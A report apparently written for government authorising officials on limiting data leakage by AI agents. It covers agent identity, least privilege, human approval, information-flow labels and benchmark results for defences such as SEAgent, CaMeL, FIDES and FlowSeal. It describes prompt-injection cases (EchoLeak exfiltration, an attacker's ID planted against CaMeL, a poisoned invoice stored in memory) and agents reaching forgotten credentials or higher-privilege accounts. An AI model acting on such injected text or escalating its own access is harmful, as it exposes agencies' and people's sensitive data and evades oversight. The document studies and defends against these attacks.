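An agency that tests an agent mainly on whether it finishes its work may learn little about what the agent disclosed along the way. The opinion piece *The Pentagon’s A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets* (Oktenli, 2026) raises this concern. In its strongest form, the argument is that a task score gives no information about disclosure.

Gurung and colleagues provide a good test, because they trained the same small model in two ways and measured both success and leakage.

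| Training | Tasks fully solved | Runs with a leak | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| For task success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| For task success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The two trained versions solved almost the same share of tasks, but one leaked eight times as often as the other. The leakier version scored slightly higher, so a buyer who saw only the task scores would have preferred it. The experiment used a small model and fictional companies, so the exact rates may not apply to a frontier model, but it shows that a high task score does not mean a model rarely leaks data.

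Task success and leakage can be related. Training the model for success alone increased both, partly because it searched more. Restricting what agents share can also make them less useful. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a program that removed unneeded data from messages and memory. In a trial of 120 scenarios, it cut leakage inside the system from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. If an agency rewards vendors only for completed tasks, they have a reason to leave such protections out.

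A good score for blocking attacks can be equally misleading. Ma and Schmid tested Faramesh, a defence that blocks unauthorised actions, with GPT-4o-mini. It stopped every attack on one benchmark. On attacked scenarios from El Yagoubi and colleagues, however, 93.95% of runs leaked data, the same share as with no defence, because the agents passed sensitive text to each other before there was any action to block. An official therefore needs separate figures for tasks completed, attacks blocked and data disclosed on each route, preferably from the same runs.

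## Setting an agent's permissions and testing it before approval

Before an agent runs, an authorising official can close many of the routes through which it might leak data and ask for test results on those that must stay open. Both steps depend on knowing which agent is acting and for whom.

### Giving the agent its own account

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use its user's login. It can then open everything the user can, and administrators don't have to create an account or choose permissions. But if a file reaches the wrong office, the logs show only that the user's account sent it. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned in a comment to NIST that investigators then cannot tell whether the person or the agent was responsible. Some of its members reported that private equity firms were already running AI assistants in email and SharePoint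 on partners' credentials. In a government office, an employee could be punished for something the agent did, or could blame the agent for a deliberate leak.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent security, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Without that tie, an agent with broad access could become a confused deputy, meaning that a user could get it to do things the user is not permitted to do. Each request should therefore carry both the agent's name and the user's, and the file system should check both. The log would then record which order the supply agent read, when, and for which officer. Administrators could also disable the agent without locking the officer out.

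An agent usually proves its permission with a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. Many early projects use tokens or keys that stay valid for a long time. NIST objects that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. A short-lived token limits the damage. If a records search takes five minutes, its token can expire after ten, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. Some systems also require the agent to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting tokens. The guidance covers how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

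The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes a stricter scheme in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), which would tie each short-lived identity to the signature of the agent's current code and model and check that identity at every critical operation. This could help with a weakness in cloud certification, which lets a provider replace a model and notify agencies afterwards. If the identity depended on the model version, a new model could not act until an administrator approved it. The provider would have to supply a verifiable signature for each version, so an agency should ask before buying whether the provider will do this.

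### Least privilege as an overlap

Least privilege means giving an account only the access it needs. An agent that acts for a person should therefore be able to take only those actions that are both permitted to the user and needed for the task. This stops the agent from fetching files the user has no right to see, and it keeps the rest of the user's access out of reach of an attack through a hostile email.

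Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error in a payroll program, and a contracts officer asks a records-search agent to summarise late deliveries under one contract.

| | Coding agent | Records-search agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user may do | Change a dozen programs, query the live payroll database, release software, send email | Read the office's contract files and the team's personnel files, search the web, send email |
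| What the task needs | The payroll program's code, a shared library, a place to run tests | All files on this contract, including some that another office holds |
| Allowed reads | The payroll program's code and invented test data | The officer's own office's files on this contract |
| Allowed writes | A separate copy of the code, and temporary files | A draft in the officer's private folder |
| Allowed destinations | The agency's code-review system | The officer's screen |
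| Blocked because the task doesn't need it | The live database, software releases, email | Personnel files, web search, email |
| Blocked because the user lacks access | The shared library | The other office's files |

When a coding agent cannot open a shared library, it should stop and report the problem so that the developer can ask the library's owners for access. Switching to a more powerful account would finish the task sooner, but it would bypass the owners' decision about access.

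The allowed routes still need protection. Hostile text in the payroll program's files could lead the coding agent to write harmful code, so another person should review the agent's changes before they are added to the main program. The records-search agent can send text only to the officer's screen, but the EchoLeak attack used an answer on a user's screen to send data to an attacker, so the agency must stop its display software from automatically loading links or images in the agent's answers.

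Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An agent that has only been instructed not to read personnel files can still open them. NIST warns that agents try many ways to reach a goal and may come across forgotten credentials that give them more access. This risk is particularly high for a coding agent on a developer's laptop, because it often runs under the developer's own account. NIST suggests a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine.

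Agencies cannot write a separate list of permissions for every request, so they will need standard profiles for common tasks. A profile for summarising one contract can be narrow, but one for a general assistant has to include nearly everything its user can do. That removes most of the benefit of restricting permissions, so officials should be reluctant to approve such a profile. On a platform as large as GenAI.mil, administrators would have to set the profiles centrally.

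If one agent passes part of a task to another, the second should get no more access than the first had for that task. No permission profile can distinguish a harmless sentence from a sensitive one sent to the same allowed destination. Doing so requires labels on the data itself.

### Actions that should wait for a person

A person should approve actions that are too risky for an agent to take alone but too useful to forbid. These include sending any message to someone outside the agency or to a recipient who is new to the task, deleting records, changing permissions, adding a connector, releasing software and submitting material for transfer to another network. Agents can usually read and draft within their limits without approval.

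The person approving an agent's message needs to see the exact recipients, the full text and every attachment. The agent's own summary is not enough, because a prompt injection that changed the message could also change the summary. The approver must also be cleared for the content and have a need to know it.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard when agents request it often. Suppose an office's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, each task needs three approvals, and a careful check takes 30 seconds. The checks would take 25 hours of staff time every day, and people would soon start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone log-in requests until the person approves one. Biometric Update's *With the US all in on AI* quotes a paper's prediction of "security risks from reflexive approval" as users face thousands of requests.

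One remedy is for a person to approve the agent's plan at the start, which NIST calls a "flight plan". This reduces the number of approval requests, but the person approves the plan before the agent has read any hostile text. Ji and colleagues exploited this weakness in CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls in advance. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to give door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that supplied the attacker's ID instead, and the agent gave the attacker access without departing from the plan. A plan for a sensitive task should therefore fix the recipient as well as the action.

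An agency can also test whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse. If they approve most of these, the official should not count human approval as a safeguard. Agents should never ask users for passwords. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, warns developers not to collect sensitive information through its questions to users.

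### What is binding and what is advice

The binding rules were written for software in general but also apply to agents. FedRAMP, for example, requires an agency to authorise a cloud service before using it. Civilian agencies must also select controls from NIST SP 800-53, which include least privilege, and defence systems have their own version of this process. An official who rejects an agent because it has too much access can therefore cite a binding requirement.

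NIST is preparing more specific guidance as control overlays. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system by selecting and explaining the controls that matter most for it. NIST plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents, but *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists agents last among five planned publications and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series. NIST intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. NIST had just renamed the project because a September executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

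NIST describes the overlays as suggestions, and the finished versions will not automatically bind anyone. Organisations can use as many or as few as they find relevant.

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), includes basic questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. Galluzzo (2026) reports in a blog post, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. The proposed project would study how logs can trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A second blog post, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed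 on 27 October. These publications are useful for designing a system, but none sets a requirement.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, give more direct advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They wrote it with ASD's ACSC, Australia's cyber security centre, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and CISA (2026) released it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations not to give agents broad access and to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, TechInformed reports. They also recommend giving each agent a distinct identity and narrow permissions, according to Enterprise Security Tech. For repetitive work, they suggest considering whether a simpler tool would do, or whether the organisation needs the process at all.

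This guidance is voluntary. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but this isn't one, and the NSA calls it an information sheet. About seven weeks before the guidance came out, the Defense Department announced Gemini agents for its unclassified networks, which carry controlled unclassified information (CUI). *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA also published ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents in October.

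While this advice remains voluntary, an official can still make separate identities, narrow permissions and a low-risk trial period conditions of use in a system's authorisation to operate (ATO). The people who run that system must then follow them.

### A test of mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, administrators set rules that neither users nor programs can override. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a version for AI agents, and tested it against prompt injection.

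Every tool in SEAgent has labels that record whether it reads, writes or executes something, how serious the consequences could be, whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents and document databases have labels too. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has travelled and checks it against its rules before each tool call. For example, a text message might tell a messaging agent to have a second agent uninstall an app. The graph would show untrusted text passing through both agents to a tool that can do harm, and SEAgent would block the call.

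Ji and colleagues used four rules. One blocks serious write or execute actions after an agent has read untrusted outside content, and another blocks email after an agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The other two allow only low-risk tools when information comes from an untrusted database or agent.

SEAgent was tested on two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo with 74 tools and InjecAgent with 80. It was compared with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart and uses a central model to plan the work. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with ranges for different kinds of harm.

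| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, hostile text in a tool's results | 7.19% to 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, hostile text from a database reaches the central model | 49.67% to 80.00% | 42.98% to 54.55% | 0% |

SEAgent's zeros follow largely from its design. If a rule forbids every serious action after the agent reads untrusted content, and the labels are correct, no wording can create an exception. This is an advantage over a filter that has to recognise hostile text. But the protection depends on the labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. An agency would have to maintain them as its tools changed.

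The evidence for groups of agents is more limited. Ji and colleagues found no large set of confused-deputy attacks to test against, so they demonstrated SEAgent's protection against them with a case study in which it stopped one agent from getting another to unlock a door.

The four rules also leave out routes that matter to government. A web search probably counts as a reading action under SEAgent's labels, so a query that reveals private facts would match none of the rules. SEAgent would then allow the search, because it allows any action that no rule forbids. A government version should instead block any action that no rule permits.

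SEAgent raised few false alarms on ordinary work. Ji and colleagues tested it on 214 tasks from another benchmark, rewritten as single requests. It wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and two (5.13%) of those that needed more. In both cases, the agent had read Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would prevent the false alarms but also give attackers a way in, because anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages.

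SEAgent's memory feature reduced performance more. It clears an agent's context after each round and uses a second model to retrieve what the next round needs. With it on, 68.29% of tool calls were correct, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but the share fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on tasks with two tools. They also compared task success in groups of up to nine agents, but without labels or rules in force, so those results cannot show how often the rules would interrupt such work.

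### What a clean test result establishes

A vendor may report that an agent leaked nothing in 300 test runs. If the agent leaks with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of no leaks in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a leak rate of 1%, the chance of no leaks in 300 runs is about 5%. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which the chance of no leaks is 5%, so for 300 runs it is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this bound.

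| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out about ten failures a day. That rate could be tolerable if each failure puts an unneeded name in an internal draft, but not if each sends a case file outside the agency. The official should decide how many failures of each kind are acceptable, then calculate how many clean runs are needed to support that limit. If the limit is one failure a year at 1,000 runs a day, the agency would need about 1.1 million clean runs, which few agencies could carry out and check.

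The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the real work. Thirty repetitions of ten scripted tasks are much weaker evidence than 300 tasks drawn at random from the office's work. If testers find a failure and the vendor fixes it, the testers need new tasks, because passing the old ones may show only that the vendor fixed those cases. Earlier runs also count for less once the agent has a new model, tool or set of instructions.

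The assumption about real work fails against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence, discards what fails and reuses what succeeds. The emails that reach the agent are therefore not a random sample of anything the testers tried, and an injection that works against one employee may work against a thousand others on the same day. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. IsolateGPT stopped every InjecAgent attack that arrived in a tool's results, but about half succeeded when the hostile text came from a database and reached the central model.

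Skilled testers who know how the defence works can give a better idea of its strength. Their report should state what they knew, how long they tried and how they changed their attacks after each failure. If four people fail to extract a file in two weeks, the agency learns something about the effort an attack requires, but it cannot work out from that how likely a real attack is to succeed. A foreign intelligence service could have more people and more time.

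The agency can get firmer evidence about permissions, because ordinary software enforces them and should give the same result each time. Testers can use the agent's credentials to try to reach every forbidden file, tool and destination, both directly and through any other agent it can contact. If the system blocks access to the inspector general's case files by every route, a prompt injection should not be able to retrieve them through that agent. The agency can automate these checks and repeat them whenever an administrator changes a connector or a permission.

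## Tracking sensitivity labels inside an agent

Information-flow control covers what permissions miss. It labels data by sensitivity and trust, and blocks any action that would send the data where its label forbids. The method is based on research for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Strict labelling gives stronger protection than a filter or an instruction to the model, but it can also stop an agent from doing most of its work. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 tries to let agents do that work without losing the protection.

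### The rules from the 1970s

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out the first version of a mathematical model of a secure computer. The developed model has two central rules: a subject (a user or a program acting for one) may read only information at or below its own level, and may write only to places at or above that level.

The reading rule resembles an ordinary clearance check. The writing rule limits where a program can save data after it has read something. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a program that reads a Secret plan. The program may not then save anything in an unclassified folder, even though the officer may open that folder. The rule applies even if the program is faulty, malicious or following a careless command, so nobody has to trust the program.

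A program may write to a level above its own because this reveals nothing to people with lower clearances, but it could still corrupt the higher file. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) addresses this problem. Its best-known policy reverses the read and write rules and applies them to trustworthiness, so a program may read only information at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places that are no more trustworthy. For example, a program that handles email from strangers cannot change an official supply database.

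Trustworthiness is harder to guarantee than secrecy. Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* explain that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad information without reading any. For example, a language model can invent a part number, and that number gets a trusted label if everything in the model's context came from trusted sources.

In 1976 Dorothy Denning generalised these levels into a lattice, a set of labels in which any two have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that still protects both items, so the join of public and CUI is CUI. The labels need not form a single ranking. If one Secret report belongs to compartment A and another to compartment B, neither label is higher than the other, and a summary of both needs the label "Secret, A and B".

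Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the secrecy and trust rules in one test for AI agents. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

where C is the sensitivity label, I is the trust label, and ⊑ means "no higher than". In other words, the destination must be approved for data that sensitive, and the data must be as trustworthy as the destination requires.

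### One CUI file and a web search

A model's output can depend on anything in its context window. Nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a particular word, so the safe default is to give the output the join of the labels on everything in the window. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from this default. Its sensitivity labels can also list who may read each item, which makes need-to-know part of the label. The join then keeps only the readers on both lists. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text drawn from both.

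Suppose a supply officer in a logistics office asks an agent why a delivery is late. The logistics and contracts offices can read the parts order, and the logistics and personnel offices can read the duty roster. Only the logistics office can see the logistics database. The table shows what the agent may do after each step.

| The agent reads | Who may receive its output | Trust | Actions still allowed |
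|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's request, which contains nothing sensitive | Anyone | Trusted | Search the web, email anyone, update the logistics database |
| A parts order marked CUI | Logistics and contracts | Trusted | Email either office, update the database |
| A duty roster marked CUI | Logistics | Trusted | Email logistics, update the database |
| An email from a supplier | Logistics | Untrusted | Show the officer an answer |

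After reading the parts order, the agent might try to search the web for the weather in Norfolk. The query contains no words from the order, but the model wrote it with the order in its context, so it is labelled CUI. A public search engine is approved only for public data, so the software blocks the search as a forbidden write to a lower level.

This applies even to a weather forecast, where it looks excessive, since the software cannot determine whether the model chose Norfolk because the officer mentioned it or because the order mentioned a shipment there. The MosaicLeaks tests found that harmless-looking searches can leak private facts.

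The agent could avoid the block on the search by searching first and reading the order afterwards. But web pages are untrusted, and under the trust rule of Costa and colleagues, an agent that has read one may no longer take consequential actions such as updating the database.

### How labels creep upwards

A join never produces a lower label, so an agent's label cannot fall while it keeps its context. Security researchers call this label creep. Starting each task with an empty context resets the label but discards what the agent has learned. If the agent loads notes from memory, it must also take on their label.

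In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied whether dividing work among several agents would help. They simulated tasks as sets of connected tool calls, without running a language model. Some calls introduced a high label, which spread to every agent that received or passed on the data. They measured the share of calls that introduced the high label or ran under it.

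Labels spread least when agents were linked directly. In one test with five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share was about 5 percentage points higher when every message went through a central coordinator, because the coordinator picks up labels even from messages it only forwards. Adding agents also reduced the spread but created more links to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for twenty.

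Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also lowered the share. For example, an agency could have one agent handle personnel files and keep those files from the agent that searches the web.

No arrangement eliminated label creep, partly because the measure, the share of calls made under a high label, includes the sensitive calls. If half the calls are sensitive, the share cannot fall below 50%. The share also does not translate directly into failed tasks, because a call under a high label can succeed. But a task that must combine CUI with a public search will be blocked however many agents split the work.

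### Who may lower a label

Some tasks therefore need an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Declassification in this sense changes only how software handles a piece of text. Only an authorised official can remove a legal classification.

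The agent's own model cannot safely make these decisions. If a hostile email has influenced the model, the same email can cause it to classify a harmful release as harmless. The decision has to come from a person or from software that the email cannot influence.

A narrow exception is safer than a general one. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that permits one release at a time, and each approval covers only a specific agent, recipient, text and version of the sources. With this system, the supply officer could approve sending the query "weather in Norfolk" to one search engine. If the agent then added a date or a unit's name, the approval would no longer apply. The system cannot control what a recipient does with the text after receiving it.

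### Keeping data away from the planner

An agent needs fewer exceptions if the model that plans its work never reads the sensitive or untrusted data. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so hostile instructions can distort its answer but cannot make it send an email.

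CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this split. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside data. For example, the program might find a unit's contact sheet, have the quarantined model extract the commander's address, and email a report to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks these records before every tool call.

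Hostile text cannot add a step to the program, but it can supply a false value, as in the smart-home attack on CaMeL. The rules for the email tool must therefore require an address from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's rules can express limits that simple labels cannot, but that its security depends on people writing each tool's rules correctly.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), however, puts the loss of completed tasks in CaMeL and similar designs at up to 30%. CaMeL's plan also cannot change in response to what the agent finds, which rules out requests such as "do everything on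 today's task list".

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to allow more flexible planning. Its planner works step by step. When a tool result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

Suppose the officer asks the agent to send the parts order to a colleague and then check the weather in Norfolk. The file tool fetches the order, but the planner receives only the placeholder "order_1". The planner then calls the email tool to send "order_1" to the colleague. The software inserts the contents, confirms that the colleague may read them, and sends the message. The planner's context is still public, so the weather search can go ahead.

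Hiding the order does not help when the planner's next step depends on its contents. The planner can then open the variable, which raises the label of the planner's context, or ask a quarantined model about the order. FIDES can force that model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and a policy may treat such an answer more leniently than free text because it leaves little room for a prompt injection.

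This argument is weaker for secrecy, because a single "yes" can reveal that a unit is about to deploy. Together, twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, and a policy based only on the form of each answer would not account for this.

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when its policy checks were on. When both had the same kind of checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner because of its hidden variables, and practical attacks succeeded against both. The protection therefore comes from the checks, and the variables make the checks less disruptive.

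*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a later design that loosens the restrictions on the second model. A sub-agent that handles untrusted data may use tools, but after it reads something untrusted, the label rules restrict which calls it can make.

### Planning under the label rules

The FIDES planner is not given the rules it must satisfy, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid this. Prudentia gives the planner its current label and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to state why it needs the contents and list the actions it will take afterwards.

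The planner can also ask the user to endorse an item. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves time, but if the user misses a hostile instruction in the email, the agent can act on it with no further checks. Kolluri and colleagues did not add a similar option for declassification. They argue that whether to release private information depends on the situation, so a person should approve each release separately.

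They tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and measured how many tasks each could complete with no human approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| No labels, approval required for every consequential action | 24.3% |
| One label for the whole context | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When people could approve blocked actions, the newer o4-mini model completed 73.2% of tasks with Prudentia and 75.7% with FIDES. Prudentia needed about half as many approvals across the completed tasks (19.2, compared with 36.8). An agency whose staff are tired of approval requests might accept the slightly lower completion rate.

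In the AgentDojo test of Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would catch and refuse every malicious action. People who approve hundreds of requests a day will approve some malicious ones, so the test does not measure how well Prudentia resists attacks when real people review its actions.

A second benchmark, WASP, did include attacks. It tests agents that control a web browser on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. The tasks favoured Prudentia because they were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do next.

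### Agents that persist across requests

Memory allows an attack to take effect later. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that, on Monday, retrieves and stores an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the agent may send the money to the attacker even if it ignores every hostile instruction in the text.

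The SPA system stores each result with its label and a short description. On Tuesday the planner receives the description but not the invoice. It writes a complete plan, and the software checks every step against the label rules before running any. When the plan retrieves the invoice, the original label comes with it, so the account number is still untrusted and cannot go into a payment.

SPA rejects the whole plan if one tool call breaks a rule. The planner gets no second attempt, because an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes. SPA also uses a small planning language with only six kinds of step, so that software can trace every flow in advance. This addresses a weakness that *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identified in CaMeL, whose plans are written in a restricted form of Python and are hard to analyse before they run.

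Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on their own version, which splits each task into several requests.

| Test | Label rules | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label rules cut completed tasks by nearly half and prevented very few extra attacks. In the single-request test, they stopped the last four successful attacks out of 949 attempts. Planning before reading any data had already stopped the rest. In the other test, the remaining 0.2% attack success rate overstates the risk, because the benchmark counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans.

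The rules may still be useful despite this. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed attacks through memory, such as the one in the invoice example. In addition, the benchmark measures prompt injection, while an agency also needs sensitivity labels to catch ordinary mistakes.

Most of the lost tasks failed because of trust rules rather than secrecy rules. SPA typically rejected a plan because it used data from an outside source in an action that required trusted input. Many legitimate tasks need to use outside data this way. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate trust requirements for each part of an action. A payment tool could then accept an untrusted description but require a trusted account number. An agency could probably recover many tasks this way without relaxing its secrecy rules.

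### Using a model to judge a release

Another way to limit label creep is to check the text an agent is about to write or share. Shim and colleagues showed that ordinary-looking collaborative work could lead agents to disclose private records, and they built a defence called FlowSeal. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every attempt to write or share text. It allows attempts that go to trusted recipients and blocks those that go to forbidden ones. For anyone else, it sends the proposed text and the protected records the agent has read to a second model, which outputs "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

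The second model does not receive the conversation, so a persuasive story told to the agent does not reach it directly. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against the three approaches that had worked well on an earlier defence and measured leakage of 0.5% to 2.3%. In a small test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, one of these approaches obtained 34.7% of items protected by a different defence and none protected by FlowSeal.

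FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best competing defence's 75.9%, but none of those tasks required the agent to share protected information. When Shim and colleagues tested legitimate requests for information whose owners would consent if asked, FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the information, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. It often failed to ask the owner for consent. This would be a serious problem for a government office that has to share CUI with authorised colleagues every day.

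The result depends on the second model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that allowed everything, 24.9% of items leaked in one of the attacks. With a rule that blocked everything, leakage was 1.3% but the agent completed no harmless tasks. FlowSeal's mathematical guarantee holds only if the second model never wrongly outputs "SAFE". Its main error was missing paraphrased protected information. The tests excluded prompt injection, which could reach the second model inside the proposed text.

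Researchers disagree about whether a model should be able to approve an agent's actions. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled word in the context influenced the output, then lets a model allow or deny the action. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to relevant evidence but cannot authorise a release by itself. *Agent libOS* similarly lets a model's judgement block an action or refer it to someone else, but not approve it.

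The stricter position suits classified information better, because one wrong "SAFE" can cause a spill. A model's judgement is easier to justify for routine CUI moving between two offices approved for it. In either case, the second model reads the protected records in full, so the agency must run it on a system approved for them.

### What the guarantees assume

All these designs need correct initial labels. If an office marks a CUI file as public, the software will release it. Even correct labels do not solve the compilation problem, because the join of several CUI records is still only CUI.

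The model itself can also be an unlabelled source of sensitive data. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and its standing instructions are trusted and public. That assumption would be false for a model trained on classified records. Its context would have to start at the classification level of its training data, even before the agent read any files.

The designs also depend on trusted tools and accurate descriptions of them. A tool that secretly copies its input to an outside company defeats the label check, because the software checks the labels against a different destination. A malicious tool description can also mislead the planner. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions until the plan is complete, but this cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 14.1%, even with the label rules off. In most cases, the software could not match the plan to a real tool.

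An agent can also leak information through its choice of actions. Suppose it reads a protected readiness report, then searches for train times if the unit is ready and for spare parts if it is not. Neither query contains protected text, but someone who sees the query can infer the unit's status. FIDES does not guarantee protection against this. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would forbid nearly all public actions after the agent had read anything secret.

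SPA does cover choices that appear in its plans. Any action that depends on a protected fact inherits that fact's label, so SPA would reject both searches. Neither system covers signals such as the timing of network traffic.

The product has to enforce the labels everywhere. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft Copilot led it to summarise emails whose sensitivity labels should have prevented it. An agency can check for such faults by putting marked dummy emails in every folder an assistant can search, then asking the assistant questions that only those emails answer. It should repeat the check after each update.

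The experiments with FIDES, Prudentia, SPA and FlowSeal used benchmarks and a few live test accounts, not federal systems, and do not show whether any agency uses these designs. If a vendor advertises support for sensitivity labels, an authorising official should ask whether software outside the model checks the labels before every tool call, and how many of the office's real tasks the agent can complete with those checks turned on.

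## Moving data and models between separated networks

Label rules can control what an agent does with data inside one system. Between NIPRNet and SIPRNet, the main protection is separation, but data and software still have to move in and out of SIPRNet, the Secret network. Its analysts need unclassified reports, its administrators need software updates, and new AI models have to come from the companies that trained them. Staff also send results and warnings out to colleagues on unclassified networks.

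### Physical and logical separation

Physically separate networks share no machines or cables and have no connection between them. This separation is called an air gap. Logically separate networks share some equipment, and software or encryption keeps their data apart. Sharing costs less, but a flaw in the separating software could expose every network on the equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines an air gap as physical separation but also uses the term for networks that only software or encryption keeps apart. An official who hears that an AI system is "air-gapped" should therefore ask whether the separation is physical or logical.

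Carrying a disc or memory stick across an air gap briefly connects the two networks, and attackers have used such media to get into isolated systems.

Data moved up to a Secret network could bring in malicious software, and data moved down to a less classified network could reveal secrets. An attacker can combine the two by sending up a program that hides Secret data in files that staff later release.

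### Discs, one-way links and guards

The simplest way to move a file between separated networks is to copy it onto a disc and carry it from one to the other. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), only designated staff may do this, and the component's authorising official or a senior alternate must approve the use of removable media. DISA's software developers often burned CDs by hand. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that in June 2025 they gained an approved link between their unclassified (IL5) and Secret (IL6) development environments. The Army issued a policy on similar cloud services in January 2025. These services can move data in either direction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*.

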